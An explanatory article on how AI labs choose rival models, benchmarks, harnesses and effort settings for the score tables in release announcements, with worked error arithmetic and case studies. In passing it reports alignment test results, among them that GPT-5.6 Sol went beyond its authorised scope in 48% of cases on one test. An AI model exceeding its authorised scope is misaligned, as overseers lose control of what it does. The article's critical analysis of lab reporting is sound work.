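# How AI labs choose comparisons and omit details when they announce new models

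## What does a lab publish when it releases a model?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models and, in most cases, sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. When a lab releases a model, it publishes a release announcement, which is a blog post or press release that usually gives the model's scores on several standard tests. The announcement often includes a table comparing those scores with other models' scores. The lab makes this table itself, choosing the rival models, the tests and the test settings. It also decides how much to disclose about the model's size, training and behaviour in safety tests. Critics argue that these choices tend to flatter the new model even when every number in the table is correct.

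### The documents of a release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, is a fairly typical announcement. It opens with the claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" roughly means that the model acts as its developers and users intend). It then presents record scores, demonstrations, praise from customers such as the legal software firm Harvey, and prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nine tables at the bottom compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and four models from Anthropic and Google, and footnotes explain how OpenAI ran the tests. Anthropic's announcements are much like OpenAI's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) starts with feats from prerelease testing, including a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours, and gives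 speed and price a few lines later.

Many labs also publish a system card with a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do. The card is a much longer document, mostly about safety and capability tests, and its likely readers are safety researchers, regulators and specialist journalists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

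An announcement can cover a result much more briefly than the system card does. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used one sentence to report that the level of misbehaviour in its main alignment test, such as deception or help with misuse, was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It referred readers to section 6.2.3.1 of the 319-page system card for the details.

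System cards also change after release. OpenAI keeps its cards, along with addenda for later versions, on a separate site, *Deployment safety*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Six days later, the company expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caution applies to one of the announcement's headline figures, OpenAI's report that Astra went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases on one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

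A model card is shorter, and the format is older than today's chatbots. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes them as simple, structured overviews of a model's design and evaluation. They cover known limitations, safety performance and the measures the lab took to reduce risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names developers among the people the company hopes to help.

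A lab may also publish a technical report for researchers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares such reports to academic papers on a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. A report can come out after people have started using the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) promised one report per model family, with the next to follow only after the general release of the 2.5 series. Until then, people using the preview had the model card to rely on.

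Finally, developer documentation is the manual for programmers who build software on the model. It includes the model's name in the API (the interface through which other programs send it requests), the available settings and the limits on use. The press rarely covers it, but it is often the best place to find out which settings an ordinary customer gets.

### How to read a table of scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance 400 science questions with one point for each right answer. A score means little in isolation, so a lab usually prints it beside the score of a comparison model, or baseline. Take two invented models, A and B, in a table from the lab that built A:

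| | Model A (new) | Model B (comparison model) |
|---|---|---|
| Science benchmark, 400 questions | 84% | 81% |
| Coding benchmark, 100 tasks | 62% | 48% |
| Harness for the coding benchmark | A's lab's own, three attempts per task | Standard public version, one attempt |
| Effort level | Maximum | Medium |
| Who measured the score | A's lab | B's lab |

In a real announcement, the last three rows would probably be in footnotes, if they appeared at all. Both columns show self-reported scores, meaning the lab that built each model also measured and published them.

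Model A's lead of 3 points in science looks like a finding. But if the benchmark's designers had drawn a different 400 questions, both scores would have come out slightly differently, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.8 percentage points for Model A and 2.0 for Model B. The standard error of the gap between them is √(1.8² + 2.0²), or about 2.7 points. Two equally good models would therefore end up 3 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. (If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison usually gives a smaller error, but it requires the individual answers and not just the totals.)

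In 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Even with that many questions, by the same arithmetic, the standard error of the gap is nearly 0.4 points, about as large as the gap itself. In his July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that differences of under one point don't matter for another reason: benchmark scores track real-world performance too loosely.

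The 14-point gap in coding is twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. But Model A had three attempts at each task and Model B had one, which may explain some of the gap. The number of attempts is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness also includes the prompts, tools, memory and limits, and a better one can raise a score without any change to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, and disclosed this in a footnote.

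Effort levels differ between the columns too. The effort level controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the setting as a control over the mix of quality, cost and latency (the time a user waits). More effort generally raises both the score and the price. OpenAI notes that the scores in the Astra announcement are the maximum at any effort level, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may well get worse results.

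As labs add safeguards, it also matters whether a system has a fallback model, a second model that answers when the first one refuses or a filter blocks it. For a health benchmark in the same announcement, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as the fallback wherever Claude Fable 5.1 refused, so the score in the Fable 5.1 column may partly reflect Opus 5's answers.

### Why announcements matter

For a long time, claims to have built the best system usually appeared in peer-reviewed research papers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 model releases in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* and argue that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced papers in this role. They think these posts now define the state of the art for researchers as well as the public.

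Labs probably publish this way partly because peer review is slow. Baack and colleagues say the leading AI conferences usually take five to six months from submission to publication. Google DeepMind's list has model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, so a reviewed paper on the first of these could easily have appeared after the lab had replaced the model three times. But a referee can hold a paper back until it includes a missing comparison or error estimate, and nobody outside the company can do that with a blog post.

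Journalists often have little besides the announcement to work from on release day. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) opens with Anthropic's claim that the new model exceeds all of the company's earlier releases. The article properly attributes the claim, but the reader is still left with the lab's own assessment. Researchers disagree about how credulous the press is in general. Baack and colleagues cite Nielsen (2024), who argues that journalists covering AI often take industry claims at face value. They also cite Magalhães and Smit (2026), who studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil and found a more mixed picture, with reporters treating AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open.

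People also use the numbers to decide which lab is ahead and often which model to use, Chan wrote. He advised them to try the models on their own tasks where they can, but that takes far more work than reading a table. Investors presumably watch the same tables, since a lab's standing against its rivals affects what it can sell.

Fewer people see results that appear only in a model card or system card. Baack and colleagues make this point about safety, which labs typically leave to documents less public than the announcement.

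### Four choices, and what counts as selective reporting

Four choices shape what a reader of the announcement learns:

- Rivals: which other models, and which versions of them, the lab uses as comparison models.
- Benchmarks: which tests the lab reports, out of the many it could run or has already run.
- Test conditions: which harness, effort level and number of attempts each model gets, and whether they match.
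- Facts about the model: what the lab discloses about size, training, openness and safety tests.

Every announcement involves all four choices, and making them is not wrong in itself. A lab reports selectively only when it publishes a favourable subset of the available results or comparisons without saying how it chose them. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A's lab tests both on twenty benchmarks. Chance alone will put A ahead on about ten. If the lab publishes only those ten, its table will show A ahead on every benchmark, and every figure in it will be accurate.

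Inventing or altering a score is a different problem, because the published result is untrue and repeating the test can expose it. Chan considered outright fraud rare and found the specific scores in announcements "almost always correct", so he advised readers to look past the headline to the exact benchmarks, comparison models and methods behind it.

If a lab trains a model on the test questions, the model may memorise the answers, and even an accurately reported score will then overstate the model's ability. This can happen by accident, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and labs train on web text. In a milder version, a lab tunes its model to the form of a test without using the questions themselves.

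A blog post cannot hold sixty results, so a lab may leave some out for lack of space, which is hard to tell apart from selective reporting. The lab can state its rule for choosing, such as repeating the benchmarks from its last announcement, or link to the full results. Without either, an outsider can only infer selective reporting from patterns, such as a benchmark that disappears once a rival leads on it, and the inference can be wrong. Baack and colleagues think announcements are unlikely to include every benchmark the labs run internally, but the internal results are not public.

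Labs can report selectively without intending to deceive. Chan pointed out that labs have trouble knowing how good other companies' models are, especially when a company updates a model without publishing new scores. A lab may use an outdated figure because it is the only official one.

A lab has an incentive to make its models look good, because it sells access to them and a reputation for having the best one brings customers and attention. The people who choose the comparisons work for the lab. They risk little by leaving out an unfavourable comparison, but if they publish a false score on a public benchmark, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test and discover it.

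An announcement is also an advertisement, so a lab can't be expected to publish every result where a competitor won. OpenAI did publish some. In its table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from an independent testing firm, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. The same announcement opens by calling Astra the most intelligent model in the world. Most readers probably know how to discount a slogan like that, but a table with decimal places and footnotes looks much more like science. Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks in it as "marketing tools as much as they serve a scientific process".

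## Which rival models do labs compare against?

A model's score can look better or worse depending on which model it is compared with. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. That was about twice the 29.0% scored by its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but below the 64.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was then about three weeks old. Anthropic's launch table made the comparison with Opus 5, according to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), a critique of the launch page.

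A lab can't compare a new model with every model on the market, so it has to leave most of them out. The new model looks better if the lab compares it with an old version of a rival, its own predecessor, a rival's smaller model or only the class of models where it does well, or if the lab leaves out the strongest competitor.

### An outdated version of a rival

When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scored nearly the same on MMLU, but the gaps were wide on other tests. Opus scored 50.45% against GPT-4's 35.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level reasoning; 84.9% against 67% on the coding test HumanEval; and 60.1% against 52.9% on the mathematics test MATH.

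Chan traced the GPT-4 figures in Anthropic's Claude 3 table to OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of the original public version, gpt-4-0314. By the time Claude 3 came out, OpenAI was selling GPT-4 Turbo, in versions dated November 2023 and January 2024, so Anthropic was comparing its new model with a year-old one. Many readers took the table to mean that Claude 3 Opus was much better than the GPT-4 then available.

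A footnote in Anthropic's report mentioned that Microsoft researchers had found higher scores for GPT-4, and better prompts seemed a possible reason. Chan read the researchers' source code and found that they had tested GPT-4 Turbo and used no special prompting.

Most of Anthropic's lead disappears when the GPT-4 column uses the Turbo scores. GPT-4 Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both have results and is competitive on the rest. On MMLU, Opus leads by only 0.3 points (86.8% to 86.5%). The Microsoft team did not run GPQA, where Opus had led the old GPT-4 by almost 15 points. Chan reports that Opus beats Turbo only slightly on that benchmark.

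Chan thought it reasonable for Anthropic to use OpenAI's official scores, and he called the mistake small. From his own use of the models, he still rated Claude 3 slightly above everything in the GPT-4 family at the time, so the table probably ranked the models correctly even though its margins were badly wrong. However, Anthropic knew about the higher, unofficial scores, since it cited them, and it probably could have tested GPT-4 Turbo itself, since a team at Microsoft had done so.

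### The lab's own predecessor

A comparison with the previous model is useful to existing customers, who have to decide whether to upgrade. It is also easier to do well, because the lab knows both models and can run them in the same harness. But it doesn't show whether the new model is better than other labs' models.

Maier counts nine rows in the Opus 5.5 table, each comparing the new model with Opus 5. He calls the launch page clear and specific, and credits Anthropic with choosing its own previous model over a weaker competitor. But he objects that Anthropic produced both columns and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic says it tested at maximum effort, but according to Maier it doesn't give the effort level for the Opus 5 column. If Anthropic ran Opus 5 at a lower setting, that would explain some of the doubling in science. Maier says he has no evidence of this beyond the omission.

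Scores that OpenAI had already published allow a partial check. OpenAI included Opus 5 in its GPT-6 Astra announcement, where it gave the maximum score at any effort level. Five of the nine benchmarks appear there in what looks like the same form. (A sixth, OSWorld 2.0, appears with a different set of tasks.)

| Benchmark | Opus 5, Anthropic's figure | Opus 5, OpenAI's figure | Opus 5.5, Anthropic's figure | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure |
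|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 48.0% | 53.4% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 29.0% | 30.0% | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.6% | 63.6% | 67.7% | 57.2% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are within about a point of each other on four of the five benchmarks. OpenAI may have copied some of its figures from Anthropic, but Anthropic would have published those before it released Opus 5.5, when it had good reason to show Opus 5 at its best. So the doubling in science is probably not the result of Anthropic handicapping Opus 5 in the comparison.

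FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, is the exception. Anthropic reports a score for Opus 5 that is 5.4 points lower than the one OpenAI reports. With OpenAI's score, Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 would be 1.0 point instead of 6.4. A different effort setting could explain the gap, but so could a different harness or a change in the scoring.

A reader of Maier's nine pairs would not see the Astra column. In it, Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, one of them by only about a point, and behind on two. The comparison is rough because each lab ran its own tests, but it doesn't look as if Anthropic was hiding a general defeat. The independent ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts Opus 5.5 ahead, at 59 to about 57.

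The table may have had more columns than the two Maier discusses. In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) reported on launch day that the new scores largely exceed those of Claude Fable 5.1, and illustrated this with a screenshot of Anthropic's table. But Fable 5.1 is also an Anthropic model, as are all the models Anthropic names in the opening of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic also calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" there, and readers need other labs' scores to judge that claim.

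A new model looks more impressive when its lab compares it with a weak predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), which came out six days after Opus 5.5, opens by comparing the new model's 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Sonnet 5's 10.3%. Much of that sevenfold rise reflects Sonnet 5's low score. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5.5 is two points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from many occupations. But the opening gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which cost the same as Sonnet 5.5 in Franzen's price list from that month, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A buyer at that price would probably care more about how Sonnet 5.5 compares with Sol than with Sonnet 5.

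### Smaller rivals and missing ones

Labs usually sell models in several sizes, and a lab can compare its largest model with a competitor's smaller one. Since labs rarely publish sizes, price is often the best clue to size. The only Google model in the GPT-6 Astra tables is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. According to Franzen's list, until the end of 2026 it cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, about a thirteenth of Astra's price.

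Flash may not have been an easy comparison, even though it is a small model. It was only 2.5 points behind Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was also much newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from Google's more expensive line that Anthropic had used as a comparison in May. If Google had nothing stronger on sale in early September, Flash was the right model to include. Readers need to check a rival's whole range before concluding that a lab chose a small model because it was easy to beat.

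A lab can also leave out a strong rival altogether. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the graphs in OpenAI's announcement. He notes that some show only OpenAI's models, and the rivals he names in the graphs are Fable and Opus, with no mention of Gemini. If Gemini 4 Carbon was indeed missing, OpenAI left out the third-ranked model while including the one below it. OpenAI was hardly avoiding its strongest rival, though, since it included Fable 5.2, the only model ranked above Astra.

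Some announcements mention rivals without naming them. In the text of *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, Anthropic compares the model by name only with its own Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Other labs' models appear only in phrases such as "all other models" and "the next-best model". For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Readers can't tell from that sentence which model came second or which models Anthropic considered. In one anecdote, Opus 5 finds the root cause of a software bug that "a competing model" fixes only on the surface. Readers can't repeat that comparison because Anthropic doesn't name the competing model.

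OpenAI had a particular rival in mind when it launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" inside the company after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Executives said they had been working on the model for many months and that it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3 (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

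In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, Altman called GPT-5.2 "the smartest generally-available model in the world". Supporting that claim required a comparison with Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both less than a month old, because an improvement over GPT-5.1 could not show that GPT-5.2 beat its rivals. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a table that compares the three models' scores on reasoning tasks.

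### Comparison within a favourable class

The term "generally-available" in Altman's post limits the comparison to models that anyone can use, excluding those still in testing or offered only to selected customers. The same limit would later have excluded Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity work or biomedical research.

Labs also commonly limit the comparison to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company may need such a model, so the best closed model is irrelevant to it. But for someone who only wants good answers from a chatbot, "the best open-weight model" could be much worse than several products at the same price. The claim is fair as long as it includes the label "open-weight". If the headline drops the label and the table still contains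 only open-weight models, readers will think the new model was compared against closed models too.

Price classes are harder to judge, because list prices and actual costs can differ a lot. GPT-6.2 Sol's price per token is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. Artificial Analysis found that the two score about the same on its index, but that Sol costs roughly 15% as much per task, because cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses. A lab can therefore call two models similar or quite different in price, depending on which measure it prefers. Almost any model can lead its price class if the class is narrow enough. Artificial Analysis described Meta's low-cost Muse Ember as the cheapest model scoring 36 on its index, which is useful to a buyer on a tight budget but doesn't show whether 36 is a good score.

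Labs increasingly plot score against cost, so a model can come out ahead without the highest score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as giving better results with fewer output tokens. Mowshowitz found that in most of the graphs, Claude Fable and Opus had top scores similar to those of the OpenAI models, but the OpenAI models reached any given score at a much lower price. He thought OpenAI had "somewhat selected" the graphs to look that way. The first and most extreme graph showed Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, where it is very expensive but also leads the Artificial Analysis index. At the next setting down, Mowshowitz reports, Fable and Astra tie at 62.

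In this case, the selected graphs gave a broadly accurate impression. By Artificial Analysis' own measurements, OpenAI's models make up most of the cost-per-task frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Anthropic had made the same kind of argument for Opus 5 in July, when it reported that the model outperformed every other at any given cost on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

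### The columns in recent announcements

The choice of comparison models varies even between launches by the same company. The table lists the comparison models in four launches by OpenAI and Anthropic, including the lab's own earlier models.

| New model | Comparison models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic's Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenAI |
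| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Maier |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Claude Fable and Opus models in most graphs, only OpenAI models in some | Mowshowitz |

The columns for Opus 4.8 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. At launch, Anthropic reported 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The same row showed both the improvement over the last version and the lead over OpenAI. If Maier's description is complete, Anthropic dropped rival models from its comparison four months later.

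The Opus 4.8 and Astra tables have no columns for Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, although Franzen's price list shows that all four were selling models in September. Leaving them out hides some cheap alternatives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours, roughly a tenth of Astra's price, and a customer with simple tasks might accept a lower score for that. The omission probably doesn't make the new models look smarter, because the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally scored higher than those from the four missing companies.

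### Innocent reasons, and how to check them

Sometimes a rival is too new to include, because tests take time to run and a company may settle the contents of its announcement days before the launch. But labs can add recent rivals quickly when they want to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within a week of Gemini 3 Pro's release. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as 80.9%, ahead of both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and complains that the chart exaggerated the lead because its axis did not start at zero. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* also gives 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was then five days old.

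When a rival model is only days old, a lab has a good excuse for not rerunning a benchmark on it. But the lab can still include the rival by copying the score from the rival's announcement, if both labs use the same benchmark. Newness is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving out a rival with a published score, and weaker still if the lab hasn't updated its page a month later.

Refusals are another reason a model's score may be missing. A rival that runs a biology benchmark on Claude Fable may end up measuring the model's safeguards instead of its ability. A lab can get around this by sending refused tasks to a fallback model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 when Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused tasks on Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark. If a score is missing because of refusals, the lab can state the refusal rate, and a related model with looser safeguards should still have a score. The Astra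 tables have no scores for Opus 5 or the Fable models on three life-science benchmarks. Anthropic was already sending Opus 5 biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, so something besides refusals probably explains the missing Opus 5 scores.

Cost is a weak reason for a company that trains frontier models to leave a rival out of its comparisons, because testing one is a small expense for it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the lab runs each one five times, and every run uses 200,000 output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the output costs $5,000. Input tokens could multiply the bill several times, and a full table needs many benchmarks, so a university group might well have to leave out a model. A frontier lab is probably shorter of staff time than money in the last week before a launch.

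Labs can also struggle to know which version of a rival to test because, as Chan notes, a name like GPT-4 covers a family of models. Both davinci and code-davinci-002 were "GPT-3" models, but code-davinci-002 was much better on every benchmark. OpenAI later withdrew it, so outsiders could no longer test it. A careful lab gives the exact version and the date of the score. If the Claude 3 table had labeled its GPT-4 column "gpt-4-0314, March 2023", readers could have spotted the problem themselves.

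Contract terms may also stop a lab from testing a rival's model or publishing the results. Some software companies have long used licence terms that forbid customers to publish benchmark results. The terms between OpenAI and Anthropic evidently allow some testing, because OpenAI reports in a footnote that it evaluated all the Claude models on a health benchmark itself. Restricted access is a bigger obstacle. A competitor can't easily test Mythos if Anthropic has to approve each user, though it can still quote scores that Anthropic has published and label them as Anthropic's.

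Most of these reasons, such as a rival being too new, too expensive or too ready to refuse, should leave gaps on benchmarks the rival would have won as well as ones it would have lost. If the gaps are mainly on benchmarks where the rival is strong, selective reporting becomes the more likely explanation. A reader can test this as Chan did, by finding the rival's current scores elsewhere and adding them to the table. This test works only when both labs used the same version of the benchmark and similar settings, and labs often change both between releases.

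## Which benchmarks do announcements report?

Labs often don't report the same benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks in 2025's release announcements appeared in only one lab's announcements. Readers comparing new models from two labs have to rely on the few benchmarks both labs report, or on the scores one lab publishes for the other's model.

### What eleven labs reported in 2025

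Baack and colleagues chose the labs by their results on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and by their place among the notable models in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcement for each of 139 releases. Twenty-seven announcements mentioned none, and the other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total.

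The researchers had to use some judgement in counting. For example, they treated "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as one benchmark, and used dates and footnotes to work out which version of a changing benchmark a lab had run. In the analysis, they counted different sizes of one model as a single release, which probably explains why their percentages of releases fit a total of about 94 rather than 139.

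They then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as coding or translation, by what each benchmark's creators claim it measures. One author did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so nobody knows how often a second person sorting independently would have agreed. The counts of labs and releases don't depend on the sorting. The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether labs used to share more benchmarks. It also leaves out model cards and system cards, so a benchmark that a lab reported only there counts as absent.

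Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 appeared in only one lab's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If labs chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about one time in five.

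Different groups of labs also favour different tests. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the square root of the number of labs times the number of releases, so a test that one lab reports 25 times ranks no higher than one that five labs report once each in five releases. These are some of the ranks:

| Benchmark | All | Western labs | Chinese labs | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
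| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| MMLU | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

The overall figures probably overstate the problem for two rival chatbots, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, and nobody expects an image generator to report a coding score. Labs also share some popular tests, with 74.5% of announcements including at least one of the top five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. That doesn't guarantee that two models can be compared, since one lab may report GPQA Diamond and another MMMU.

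Labs don't always agree on what a shared test measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Readers who see a high reasoning score may not realise it comes from programming problems.

### Tests that labs make themselves

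Labs reported scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves. Ten of these were OpenAI's. The practice seems to be growing, since 52.8% of the 36 came out in 2025, but a one-year sample of announcements would include many recent benchmarks anyway.

A lab can have a good reason to build its own benchmark. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have already seen the old vulnerabilities in the test, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities that were at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra did worse on OpenAI's version, scoring 39.0% compared with 100% on the original.

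A lab that makes its own test decides which tasks go into it and can use it throughout the model's development, while competitors see it late or never. In OpenAI's Astra announcement, eight of the 40 rows are labeled "internal", and only four of those include a score for another company's model. Astra leads in all four. The lead may well be real, but outsiders can't rerun the tests to check because they don't have them.

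None of the 231 benchmarks from 2025 dealt with bias, potential harms or safety, which labs usually left to model cards and system cards. Baack and colleagues note, for example, that no announcement tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. This has started to change, as the Astra announcement includes a table of six alignment tests. Four are internal and two are variants of ExploitGym, another test of software attacks. Only one of the six rows has scores for rivals, so readers can see that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol but learn much less about how it compares with Claude.

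### Comparing two launches

A company choosing a coding model in September 2026 might compare Anthropic's June announcement of Claude Fable 5 with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's headline coding result was 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but OpenAI's tables don't include that benchmark.

Both labs reported FrontierCode scores, but they used different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic's table gave Fable 5 a score of 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, according to *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026). Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, where OpenAI listed Fable 5 at 53.5%. On a third version, Extended, Fable 5 led by 64.9% to 64.5%. The two models are practically tied on Main and Extended. Because Fable 5's scores range from 29% to 65% depending on the version, comparing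 its Diamond score with Astra's Main score would wrongly suggest that Astra is almost twice as good.

The comparison works only because OpenAI included a column for Fable 5. In 13 of the 40 rows, no rival has a score.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with four leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba. Agarwal and Jain found a score of 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, but no scores from Anthropic on three other coding benchmarks, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. They point out that such gaps can make a capable model seem absent from a field where it is competitive. They couldn't tell from public documents whether a lab had skipped a test or had run it and not published the result.

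A lab can remove doubt about why a competitor's score is missing by giving the reason. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Google explained that it left out Claude Opus 4.6 on two science olympiads because the model returned empty answers, and GPT-5.2 on a programming test because the connection to OpenAI's API kept timing out. Readers may still wonder whether Google could have done more to get those scores.

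### FrontierMath and the o3 score

A test from an outside organisation can still have close ties to the lab that reports it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Almost all of the problems are secret; Our World in Data counts only 12 public ones. OpenAI used the benchmark to present a new model, o3, on 20 December 2024. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying that every other model available scored below 2%, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation for each answer.

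OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it was to get only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

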